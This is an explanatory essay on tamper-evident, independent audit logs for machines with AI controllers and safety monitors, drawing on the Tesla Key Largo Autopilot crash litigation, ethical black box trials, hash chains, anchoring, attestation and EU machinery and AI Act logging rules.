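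About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's control units to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data for him and told him it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the unit that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew this account after finding evidence against it and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. According to a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, switching the unit on could start automatic updates and endanger the snapshot.

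Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and the video in May 2023. Tesla produced footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the control units from the Highway Patrol, and in October both sides inspected them. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the entire snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a hacker known as greentheonly found the file within minutes on a copy of the unit's memory, along with Tesla's confirmation that it had received the file. Tesla admitted that it had held the data from the beginning.

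Tesla said it had searched an index, where its system normally lists each snapshot under the identification number of the car's Autopilot computer and later under a trip number. Its staff found neither number in the index and concluded that the car had sent nothing. Tesla's lawyer told the reporters that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper.

The plaintiffs said that Tesla had hidden the data and tried to destroy it. Judge Beth Bloom ruled in April 2025 that they had not proved intent, and she set a very high bar for proving bad faith. She called the failure negligent and made Tesla pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data, but she refused to punish Tesla by deciding the case against it. Thadani and Siddiqui also describe testimony by a manager on the Autopilot team that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the server copy. It is unclear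 how this fits with the court's finding that Tesla possessed the data all along, and the testimony and ruling do not settle who did what on the server.

Each side claimed the recovered record supported its case. The video made from it shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before reaching them at 62 mph. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs' lead lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee.

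Before the trial, the judge dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let others go ahead (Fortune, 2025). On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% to blame (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2025). It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

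Tesla (2025) argued in its motion for a new trial that McGee alone had caused the crash, because he was pressing the accelerator and overriding the car's cruise control. It also called the evidence about the data irrelevant and prejudicial. The motion quotes one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. That is only her guess, but the missing record may well have cost Tesla more in damages than its contents would have.

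Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief that Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed on 9 July, asking the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory ones, which would be nearly $130 million. *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla's appeal, still listed the case as pending in August 2026. No ruling appears to have followed.

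### External servers and independent servers

A server's independence depends on who can alter, delete or withhold the data on it. Tesla's server was external, meaning that it was outside the car, so damage to the car could not destroy the copy there. But it was not independent of Tesla, the defendant, which owned the server, maintained the index and carried out the search.

The two properties can come apart in either direction, as these options for the trolley's log show:

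| Where the log is | Could a crash destroy it? | Who could delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory card on the trolley | Yes | The trolley's owner |
| Server in the owner's office | No | The trolley's owner |
| Server run by the trolley's maker | No | The maker |
| Sealed recorder on the trolley that only an inspector can open | Yes, unless it is built to survive | The inspector |
| Server run by an outside body | No | The outside body |

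The sealed recorder is independent of the owner even though it isn't external. The maker's server is also independent of the owner, but not of the maker, which matters if the accident raises doubts about the trolley's design. An audit server therefore has to be independent of everyone the record might incriminate.

A record can go missing without anyone being dishonest. According to the court in the Florida case, a careless search kept the file from the plaintiffs for about 17 months. A separate organisation with its own copy and index would probably have found it. Techniques such as hash chains and hardware attestation can help show that nobody has altered a log or the software that writes it, but they do not make the log's owner search for it properly or hand it over.

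The receipt stored in the car did much to settle whether the file had arrived. An audit system can make such receipts routine. The trolley could send each entry to two servers with different administrators, and each server could confirm receipt to the other, so that neither administrator could plausibly deny having received it. The trolley should also keep its own copy until both servers have confirmed. The Tesla marked its copy for deletion after a single confirmation, and the file survived only because nothing overwrote it while the police held the unit. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract the data from a newer car because Tesla has since tightened access, so plaintiffs in a similar case today may not be able to recover data this way.

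### Independent audits

Keeping a log outside the operator's control is of little use if nobody competent examines it. In *Governing AI safety through independent audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021) proposed regular outside audits for highly automated machines and software whose failure can kill or cause serious loss. The group included a former chairman of the NTSB, NASA engineers and a representative of the insurer Swiss Re.

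The proposal has three parts. Developers assess the risks before a system goes into use. The system then keeps an audit trail, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that covers near misses as well as accidents. Finally, auditors check the system against the rules of the place and industry it operates in, and find it either compliant or non-compliant with each rule. For the trolley, one rule might be that the monitor's speed limit never exceeded 2 m/s during the year, which an auditor could check from the log.

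Falco and colleagues take financial auditing as their model and name three possible enforcers. Insurers could refuse to cover a machine without a risk assessment and continuous logs. They have their own need for the logs, which help them determine who caused an accident. In one of the paper's examples, a garage repairs a self-driving car's flat tyre and disturbs its sensors, later causing a crash. Courts could treat the lack of an audit as a sign of negligence, and government agencies could fine operators or shut them down. Falco and colleagues would start with incentives such as tax benefits while regulators are still learning about the risks.

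One objection is cost. The reply is that a general set of ethical principles is even harder to enforce, and that each industry can decide which systems need an audit. Falco and colleagues concede that their plan for separate oversight boards in each industry would require many new bodies and the money to run them, but they don't estimate how much. Storage would be cheap for a machine like the trolley. At 100 bytes per cycle, its log would grow by 7.2 MB an hour, or about 63 GB in a year of continuous running. The auditors' time would cost far more and could seriously burden a small firm with one machine.

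Companies may also fear for their trade secrets. Under the proposal, the auditor sees the confidential material and only the verdict becomes public. This works well for operating limits, because an auditor can compare the trolley's commands and measurements with its limits without seeing the network's coefficients. It works less well after an accident, because replaying a bad command requires the network itself. The company would have to give the auditor a copy or let the auditor run it on the company's premises.

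Privacy is the hardest objection to answer. Falco and colleagues want companies to publish anonymous data on accidents and near misses for outside researchers to learn from. They note that in aviation, disclosing individual reports is voluntary and only aggregate analyses become public. But removing names may not be enough, since the time and place of a car crash can identify the people in it. Even from the trolley's log, a reader can tell when its operator started work and took breaks. Publishing only summaries and giving full records to accident investigators would protect people better, but leave researchers less to examine.

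The proposal is weakest on the independence of the auditors. Falco and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor may have a financial reason to falsify a report. They suggest that licences, fines and the threat of losing the right to practise could outweigh that incentive, as in financial auditing, although they also cite Enron as an example of financial auditing failing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the same objection to newer schemes in American states, under which AI developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Connecticut has enacted a pilot of this kind with up to five certifiers.

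The essay proposes compulsory insurance instead. The version in AI Frontiers explains that an insurer has to pay the claims if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to assess the risk accurately and to keep watching after the contract begins. This is a good reason to let insurers inspect logs before an accident. After an accident, their interest changes, because an insurer pays less if the record clears its client. An insurer should therefore not hold the only copy of the log, for the same reason that Tesla was a poor sole keeper of its crash data.

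## What the log contains, and how it is kept intact and complete

An audit server can keep only what it receives, so having an independent party run it makes little difference if the trolley's entries omit the limit in force or if half of them never arrive.

### The fields of an entry

The table shows a useful entry for the cycle in which the monitor blocked "hold 2 m/s" at 18.75 m. The last column compares the entry with the draft standard that *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposed for robots that deal directly with people. The ethical black box is the robot flight recorder that Winfield and Jirotka called for in 2017.

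| Field | Trolley's entry | Question it answers | In the 2022 draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:07.250 | When did this happen? | Yes, from two clocks |
| Sequence number | 48,211 | Is an entry missing? | No |
| Measured state | 18.75 m, 2.0 m/s, brake current 0 A | What was the machine doing? | Optional |
| Proposed command | Hold 2 m/s | What did the network ask for? | Partly, as a decision code |
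| Applied command | Full braking | What did the actuator receive? | Optional |
| Limits in force | At most 2 m/s, 0 to 20 m | Which rules applied? | No |
| Monitor's verdict | Blocked, would stop at 20.05 m | Did the monitor intervene, and why? | No |
| Fault codes | None | Had any part reported a failure? | Battery and Wi-Fi status only |
| Versions | Network 12, monitor 3, with checksums | Which programs were running? | Robot and recorder only |

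The brake takes 0.1 s to respond, so its current rises two entries later. To tell whether the brake worked, a reader also has to look at the neighbouring entries.

Most of the draft's gaps exist because it does not assume a monitor. It has a spare field that each manufacturer can define, where a trolley maker could put the limits and the verdict. But two makers would probably do this differently, so an investigator would need a separate guide to each machine, which a standard is supposed to avoid.

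*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a software design that comes closer to the table. It is a recorder for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by giving commands to other software. Each entry holds the proposed action, the action that ran, the verdict of any rule that checked it, the version of that rule, checksums of the agent's code and the name of any person who approved the action. The approver's name is worth recording for the trolley too, because somebody may override its monitor or raise its speed limit for a night shift.

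Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because it varies between models and partly for privacy. *Embodied AI* proposes that robots record it where possible, along with sensor input, for the minutes before an accident. The trolley's network outputs one number, so it has no written reasoning to record. If a robot plans in words, its reasoning could show investigators what it misread, so the text seems worth keeping under restricted access.

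Limits and versions rarely change, so the trolley can write them out once in a numbered entry and refer to that number afterwards, as long as every change produces a new entry.

### Trials of the ethical black box

Winfield's group tested its recorder by staging accidents in which volunteers play the victim and the witnesses, and investigators who have not seen the script work out what happened. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to give investigators in the first scenario the recorder's data and written witness statements. The data would probably include video, voice recordings and the robot's estimate of how its user was doing.

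The pilot took place in April 2022. In its scenario, a neighbour finds an elderly man injured on his kitchen floor while his care robot, which should have called for help, wanders about. According to Winfield's blog post *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI* (2025), the two investigators correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident. Winfield did not publish their findings, because he wanted to use the scenario again.

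The third scenario, in February 2024, involved a powered exoskeleton for the arms. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse worker who scuffles with his supervisor, goes back to lifting boxes alone, and is later found unconscious after a box hit his face. The recorder stored 12 values once a second, covering muscle signals, the decisions based on them, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

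The investigators saw no arm movement in the data during the scuffle, which suggested that the worker had not pushed his supervisor. But they had little confidence in this because a fault that day had lost the muscle signals. The second accident was easier to explain because every value had dropped to zero as the worker fell, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power.

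The investigators found the muscle data hard to read and asked for a tool that would plot or replay it. They also thought they should have studied the data before the interviews so they could ask better questions. But they warned that a log records only part of what happened and can mislead. Nobody ran the same investigation without the recorder, so the trials show that its data can help but not how much.

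The draft has made less progress. When Winfield announced it in *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022), he called it incomplete because it covered only the data and their format, and he promised further versions. The project's list of papers, *publications and useful links*, runs to 2025 and includes no later version. The idea has still spread. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *EBBHRD* project applies it to conversations between people and robots, and *AUDITA* (2026), a system for tracing blame among several AI agents, describes its record as a successor to the ethical black box.

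### Continuous and event-triggered recording

Besides the main fields, the owner may want motor currents, temperatures and supply voltages for diagnosing failures. With 50 signals of 8 bytes each, recorded 20 times a second, the log grows by

50 × 8 × 20 = 8,000 bytes per second,

or about 691 MB a day and 252 GB a year. That is cheap to store on a server but awkward for a small device on a slow connection. A 32 GB memory card would fill up in 46 days.

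When the card is full, the draft standard has the recorder overwrite the oldest record, so the card always holds the most recent ones. This works well if somebody collects the card soon after an accident, but if nobody suspects a fault until two months later, the records of it may already have been overwritten.

Recording less often also saves space, but it can miss short events. The draft suggests recording movements and nearby obstacles every two seconds by default. At full speed the trolley covers 4 m in that time, and an emergency stop takes only 1.1 s, so the whole stop could fall between two records.

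An event-triggered recorder samples at the full rate but keeps most of the data only briefly. It might hold the last 30 seconds in memory, overwriting older data. When the monitor intervenes or a fault code appears, the recorder saves those 30 seconds and the next 10. Each event takes 320 kB, so ten events a day come to 3.2 MB, less than half a percent of the continuous log.

Keeping only the buffered data around each event saves storage, but it loses any cause that occurred before the buffer begins, such as a technician changing a setting at the start of the shift. It also loses evidence of slow brake wear, which shows only over many ordinary runs, and the number of uneventful cycles, which is needed to turn a count of interventions into a rate. Worst of all, if the monitor triggers the recording and misses an attempt to exceed a limit, that attempt leaves no record.

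For most machines, it makes sense to record the small fields continuously and save the bulky ones, especially camera images, only around events. The owner should not save space by storing only acceptable commands, as Abeloe's retraining filter does.

### Hash chains

Anyone who can write to a plain text log can also change it. A hash chain makes changes detectable. It relies on a hash function H, which computes a kind of checksum called a hash. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find two different inputs that give the same hash. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

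h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i−1)).

A simplified hash, which can be calculated by hand, multiplies the proposed speed in centimetres per second by 17, adds three times the previous hash, and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous hash counts as zero. In the second of these three entries, the network's proposed speed is 3 m/s, which is over the limit. The last column gives the hashes that result if the owner changes this to a harmless 2 m/s.

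| Entry | Proposed speed | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 550 | 550 |
| 2 | 300, changed to 200 | 750 | 050 |
| 3 | 180 | 310 | 210 |

If the owner changes only the speed, an auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 050 and finds 750 in the log. If the owner corrects that hash as well, the third one no longer fits. (The toy function is easy to fool, since a speed of 1,300 gives the same hash as 300. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.)

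But the owner can also correct the third hash. The log then contains 550, 050, 210, and every link is valid. Rebuilding a chain this way takes a computer moments, even for millions of entries. Cutting a chain short is even easier. If the owner deletes the last two entries, the remaining entry is a valid chain of length one.

*Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) describes a hash-chained log for robots and reports that it detected all 412 corruptions in a test. Li took 103 logs of a simulated humanoid robot and, in separate trials, changed an entry, deleted one from the middle, swapped two, or duplicated one. An ordinary text log detected none of the corruptions. The result shows that the checks catch accidental damage and clumsy editing, but it is little evidence that they would catch an owner who recalculates the hashes. Li notes that detecting a wholly replaced log or a missing end requires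 a checkpoint held elsewhere.

### Anchoring

Anchoring provides that checkpoint. At regular intervals, the trolley or the audit server sends the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside party. In the example, an inspector receives "entry 3, hash 310". Comparing a chain with these numbers exposes a rebuilt chain, because its third hash is 210, and a shortened chain, because it has no third entry. The inspector needs to keep only the two numbers and never sees the log.

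Anchoring also exposes a fork, in which the owner keeps two versions of the log and shows each to a different reader. Both versions are valid hash chains, so neither reader can detect the fork alone. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, checking the hash chain alone detected none of ten forks, while comparison with the anchored hashes detected all of them.

The owner can still rewrite any entries made after the last anchor, and with hourly anchors that could be 72,000 entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and no single party can alter. At the fees they assume, each anchor costs about 0.2 cents on a network that bundles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, and $6.89 on Ethereum itself. Anchoring the trolley's log once a minute would cost about $3.30 a day on the bundling network and $9,900 a day on Ethereum.

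Many owners can use a timestamping service or a shared public register instead of a blockchain. Either does the same job, and may be cheaper and simpler, if everyone involved has agreed beforehand to trust it. Bindschaedler and colleagues see the blockchain's advantage in disputes between parties who never made such an agreement. The trolley's owner, insurer and inspector know each other from the start, so they can choose a service or register they all trust.

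An anchor proves that a certain log existed, but it cannot restore the log. If the owner loses the entries or fails to look for them properly, as Tesla did after the Key Largo crash, the outside party has a number but no log to check it against.

### Merkle trees

With a plain chain, checking one entry against an anchor requires all the entries in between. A Merkle tree avoids this. The recorder hashes each entry in a batch, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root. To show that an entry belongs to the batch, the owner supplies the entry and the one neighbouring hash needed at each level. The auditor uses these to recalculate the root and compares it with the anchored root.

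One minute of the trolley's log has 1,200 entries, so a path has 11 levels and the proof takes 352 bytes with SHA-256. The owner can give an investigator the entries from the three seconds around an accident and prove they are genuine without revealing when the operator took breaks that day.

Batches need linking as well, or the owner could drop a whole minute. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore anchor a hash of each root together with the previous anchored value,

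R_t = H(M_t, R_(t−1)),

where M_t is the root of batch t. This is the hash chain again, with a batch in place of each entry.

### The cost in time

Bindschaedler and colleagues' complete system took a median of 48 microseconds per entry on an ordinary laptop-class computer, compared with 20 for plain logging. Entries grew from 272 to 512 bytes. The trolley's cycle lasts 50 milliseconds, so the typical delay is about a thousandth of a cycle. But every hundredth entry closed a batch, and the program then also had to build the tree and sign the anchor, which took about 30 milliseconds. This work should run in a separate program because it takes more than half a cycle.

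Li's log needed only 1.7% more storage than plain text, but writing 50 entries took 894 milliseconds instead of 6, because the program rechecks the whole chain before adding each entry. The delay grows with the length of the log. Writing 500 entries took 52 seconds, about twice the 25 seconds the trolley takes to produce them. Checking only the newest link would remove most of the delay, so hash chains need not be this slow. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents a faster approach for ordinary computers, which builds the log into the core of the operating system.

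### An intact log with events missing

A valid chain shows that nobody has altered its entries, but not that the log includes every event. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals because their recorder does not capture actions that bypass it.

Suppose the trolley's recording program hangs for ten minutes while the trolley keeps running. When the program restarts, it links the next entry to the last one it wrote, so the chain passes every check even though 12,000 cycles are missing. Sequence numbers can reveal the gap if the monitor assigns one to every cycle, because the entry after 48,211 is then 60,212. If the recorder numbers the entries instead, the next one is 48,212, and the only sign of the gap is a jump in the time, which would also appear if someone had switched the trolley off for ten minutes.

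The monitor's counter has to keep its value through a restart. Otherwise the numbering begins again at 1, and entries from just before the restart can be lost without leaving a gap in the numbers. One remedy is to number the restarts as well.

Heartbeats to the audit server make gaps in the log easier to interpret, as long as the trolley sends them even when it is standing still. Without them, an hour with no entries could mean that the trolley was off, the connection had failed or the recorder had stopped working. The exoskeleton trial came close to this problem. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros clear evidence of a power failure, but later in the same paper they recommend adding a heartbeat because a faulty recorder could also have produced a row of zeros. The investigators were right about the power failure, but the data alone did not establish it. Event-triggered recorders need heartbeats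 most because they can go long periods without recording anything, even when they are working properly.

Neither method detects a command that never passed through the monitor. If someone controls the trolley through a maintenance cable, the monitor receives no commands to number. Comparing the log with an independent measurement can help. If the log's movements add up to 40 km for the month and a mechanical counter on the wheel shows 43 km, 3 km of travel went unlogged.

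### Lost connections and slow servers

The trolley must never wait for the audit server. If the monitor held back each command until the server confirmed the entry, a half-second network delay would let the trolley travel another metre at full speed. A server failure would stop every connected machine, and so could anyone able to block the network. The draft standard therefore requires data to flow only one way, from the robot to the recorder.

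In practice, the monitor puts the entry into a queue in memory and carries on, while a separate program sends the queue to the server. If the queue fills up, the monitor drops entries and counts them. But the most interesting entries, the ones just before a crash, may still be in the queue when the power fails. A recorder with its own battery can save them. The owner can also program the trolley not to begin a run unless the recorder responds, since refusing to start is much safer than stopping halfway.

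When the connection drops, the trolley has to store entries itself. At 400 bytes per cycle, an hour of entries takes up about 29 MB, which any memory card can hold, but the card must also write fast enough. *ros2probe* (2026) reports recording tests on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, where the memory card could not keep up with the robot's messages. The messages piled up in the computer's memory, and the heaviest test could not run.

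Once the connection returns, the trolley sends the backlog. These entries deserve a little less trust than the rest, because the owner had an hour to rebuild them. Nobody can change anything older, because the server already holds the last hash from before the break. The server should record when each entry arrived, so an auditor can see which ones came late.

Some entries will be lost for good, and in an ordinary chain an auditor then can't connect the entries after the gap to those before it. In *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain*, Saito (2025) gives each reading a second link that reaches further back. If this link reaches back three readings, the chain survives the loss of two in a row. In simulations with 10,000 readings, longer links kept more of the surviving readings verifiable, but the gain was small beyond about ten readings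 back.

However, Saito's simulation lost readings at random, while a real connection tends to lose many in a row. The trolley loses ten entries when the signal drops for half a second, so the second link would have to reach back at least eleven entries. Local storage protects better against outages that last minutes.

### Clock errors

The time in an entry is only as accurate as the clock that supplied it. If the trolley's clock is half a second slow, comparing its log with footage from a wall camera can misplace the trolley by up to a metre. Under the draft standard, the log records both the robot's time and the recorder's, so a difference between them is at least visible. The time an entry reaches the server provides a third reading, though it includes the network delay.

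Sequence numbers preserve the order of records even when a clock jumps. The draft's robot records have none. In its sample log, a user's "Run" command with the time 08:40:27.1 sits between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40, probably because of a copying mistake. In a real accident log, an investigator would have to decide whether the user gave the command eleven seconds earlier or the clock was wrong, and the answer might determine who was to blame.

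A sequence number gives only the order of events. A position reading with the right number may still be several seconds old, so the log needs timestamps as well as sequence numbers.

### Attesting the software that writes the log

An owner who cannot change the log afterwards might change the program that writes it. A modified recorder could turn each blocked command into an ordinary one before hashing it, and the chain and the anchors would still pass verification. Attestation addresses this by letting outsiders check which programs a computer has loaded.

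It usually depends on a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a security chip with registers that no program can set directly. A program can only add to a register, and the chip then calculates

new value = H(old value, measurement).

The measurement is the hash of the next program to be loaded. As the trolley's computer starts up, each program measures the next one before running it. Each measurement is combined with the previous value, as in the hash chain, so the final value depends on which programs ran and in what order.

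To check the trolley's software, an auditor sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs this number and its register values with a key that never leaves the chip, and the auditor compares the values with those for the approved software. The random number stops the owner from replaying an old answer.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) ties this signature to a log by including the hash of a recorded action in what the chip signs. In Sokolov's test, the check accepted a correct system. It rejected a swap of the measurement that stood for the AI model, a replayed old signature, and a forged action presented with a genuine signature. He ran the test on a software imitation of the chip, so it shows that the procedure works but not that real hardware would resist an attack.

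For the trolley, a successful check means that the computer started with the approved recorder, monitor and network, if the start-up procedure measures all three. Measuring the network's coefficients takes extra engineering that, according to Sokolov, many installations lack. The auditor also has to trust the chip's maker. The recorder may still contain a bug, because the check only compares it with the approved version, which may contain the same bug.

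Another limit is that attestation stops once the computer has started, as *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) points out. If an attacker then exploits a flaw in the running recorder, the register values stay the same. The paper advises keeping such programs small so that they have fewer flaws.

Attestation could also make the log more complete. If commands can reach the motor only through an attested program that records each one, then bypassing the recorder means changing that program, and the auditor would see the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose this as future work. Attestation would still miss commands sent over a cable that bypasses the computer.

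### Authentic readings that are wrong

An attested recorder accurately records the readings it receives, but somebody may have altered them on their way through the computer. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) describes hardware that prevents this. After start-up, a switch that software cannot reverse gives a fixed circuit sole control of the sensor. The circuit encrypts each reading with a key that no program can read. A special processor instruction decrypts the reading and releases it only if nobody has changed it or sent it before.

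A protected reading took 52 microseconds to arrive, and the system handled about 5% more readings per second than the usual software. Estimated power consumption rose from 118 to 368 milliwatts, which matters little for a trolley but a lot for a small battery-powered sensor.

The sensor's reading is protected only from the point where it enters the circuit. Noori and Shepherd exclude attacks on the sensor itself and on the quantity it measures, and Saito makes the same reservation about signed readings.

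A sensor can give a false reading even without an attacker. If the trolley works out its position by counting wheel turns, and the wheel slips on oil while braking, the sensor might report 18 m when the trolley is at 19 m. The hardware encrypts this figure, the attested recorder stores it, the hash chain fixes it in place and the inspector receives the anchor. Every check succeeds even though the recorded position is wrong by a metre. A simple mechanical switch at the 19 m mark, with its own connection to the audit server, would expose the error as soon as the trolley rolled over it.

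## What the law requires to be limited and recorded

The trolley's owner could choose to install a monitor and an outside audit server, but the law requires less. The main EU law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which sets the safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it to use.

Most of the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so its safety requirements are not yet binding in early December 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, machines that reach the market before that date must comply with the 2006 directive. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) gives the date as 14 January, probably because that summary appeared a few days before an official correction to the regulation.

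The trolley counts as machinery because it has a motor and a moving part. The regulation excludes most road vehicles, household appliances and weapons, as well as machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. It might therefore exempt a university's experimental trolley, but it would cover the same trolley in a warehouse.

### Limits and records in the Machinery Regulation

The relevant rules are in Annex III, section 1.2.1. Some apply to every control system, and others only to systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can work more or less independently of people.

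| Requirement | Control systems covered | On the trolley | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard | All | Nobody may raise the speed limit for a night shift if that would be dangerous | None stated |
| A log traces interventions and uploaded versions of safety software | All | Monitor version 3 replaced version 2 | Five years after the upload |
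| The machine stays within its "defined task and movement space" | Self-evolving | The trolley stays between 0 and 20 m | None stated |
| Software-based safety systems record data on their safety-related decisions | Self-evolving | The monitor blocked "hold 2 m/s" at 18.75 m | One year after collection |
| People can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe | Self-evolving | An engineer can tighten the monitor's limits | None stated |

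The rule on movement space requires a result and lets the maker choose the design. It does not mention a separate monitor, but one is the obvious way to comply when nobody can prove how the network will behave. Speed is not clearly part of a "movement space", so the first row is a stronger basis for the 2 m/s limit.

Until now, "intervention" has meant an act of the monitor, such as blocking a command. In the second row, it almost certainly means that somebody has interfered with the software, so a blocked command does not belong in the five-year log. Section 1.1.9 of the regulation, on protection against corruption, requires the machine to collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software, and the five years run from an upload. The European Commission's draft guide to the regulation also covers this log in its chapter on corruption and cybersecurity, according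 to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

A blocked command belongs in the one-year record if the trolley's control system counts as self-evolving. That record concerns the safety system, which on the trolley is the monitor, so the network's proposals appear in it only as the subject of the monitor's decisions. The regulation doesn't specify which fields to record, so a maker might argue that "blocked, 14:03:07" is enough. But that entry would hardly show how the monitor reached its decision, so a cautious maker would add the position, the speed, the proposed command and the limit.

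It is also unclear which decisions the record must contain. A record of only blocked commands would be tiny, but it would omit any dangerous command that the monitor wrongly approved. A record of every verdict would take up about 63 GB for a year of continuous running. A 32 GB memory card that overwrites its oldest entries would be too small, because it would hold only about six months of verdicts.

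Because the two retention periods differ, an investigator can be left with only part of the evidence. Suppose the monitor blocks a run of dangerous commands in March 2027 and the trolley injures someone in September 2028. If the version of the monitor installed in 2027 was uploaded after the trolley went into use, the log must still identify that version, but the record of the monitor's decisions that March may already be gone.

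### Who keeps the record and who may see it

The annex sets rules for design and construction, so the manufacturer must build a machine that can record and retain these data. It does not specify whose computer holds the data once the machine is in use, though in practice it will often be the customer's. A company that builds a trolley for its own use counts as the manufacturer, so it has both roles.

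A customer can also become the manufacturer by changing the machine. Under the regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" if the maker did not foresee it and it creates or increases a danger that requires certain new protective measures. For example, an owner might load a new network and carry much heavier goods, so that the trolley needs new protective devices and a modified monitor. The owner would then have to assess the modified trolley's conformity.

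The law states that both records are "exclusively" for demonstrating conformity after a reasoned request from a competent national authority, such as the agency that inspects products on the market. This clause does not give injured workers, insurers or researchers access. One of the recitals, the introductory paragraphs where the European Union explains its reasons, adds that confidentiality rules should protect manufacturers when machine data are traced.

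The word "exclusively" probably limits what the authority can demand the compulsory record for, though a strict reading might even stop the owner from using it for maintenance. An owner who wants a log for other purposes can keep a second one. Section 1.2.1 does not require a copy outside the owner's control, so the only copy may belong to the party it could incriminate, as Tesla's did.

### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

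Three of these rules, on movement space, decision records and correcting the machine, depend on the term "self-evolving", which the regulation never defines. A network that keeps learning on the rail is clearly self-evolving. It is less clear whether the term covers the trolley's network, which stopped learning before installation and keeps the same coefficients until somebody replaces them. The testing company Intertek (2025) writes that the vast majority of deployed AI systems likewise have fixed parameters.

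On the narrow reading, a frozen network is not covered because nothing about it evolves. The European Union's recitals give this some support. They describe machines that "can learn to perform new actions" and risks that arise during a product's life from an intended evolution of its behaviour. Recital 55 says compulsory outside assessment of safety software should not extend to software "incapable of learning or evolving". It also refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches". The words about self-evolving behaviour would be redundant if everything built by machine learning were self-evolving.

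The broad reading is based on what the network can do. Intertek argues that the evolution happened in training and shows in operation, so the unpredictability that worried the legislators exists whether or not learning continues. Recital 54 also supports this reading, because it justifies stricter treatment by dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen network can have all four. To fall under the exclusion in Recital 55, software must also be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which describes a hand-written interlock much better than a trained network.

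The narrow reading fits the law's wording better, although the broad reading fits its purpose. Intertek sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in the broad reading, but that does not make its argument wrong. A court could settle which reading is correct, and official guidance could reduce the doubt.

That guidance is late. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission's expert group approved four partial chapters of the guide on 5 November 2026, on subjects such as cybersecurity, seat restraints and vibration. The editorial group had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI-based safety functions. The finished guide will not be legally binding.

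For the trolley, it is safer to assume that the broad reading holds. Storing a year of records costs little, while a maker who relied on the narrow reading and lost the argument would have sold machines without a required function.

The dispute could matter more if the monitor itself is a neural network, because an outside body must assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour that ensure a safety function. The trolley's monitor is a few lines of ordinary code, so it doesn't need this assessment on either reading. The dispute does apply to Abeloe's second network, because nobody can retrain it after installation.

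### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, follow its performance after sale and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

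The AI Act's logging rules were also going to apply to high-risk AI in machinery. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products subject to only a few general provisions of the Act, which do not include the logging articles. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French body concerned with occupational risks, says the aim is to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments.

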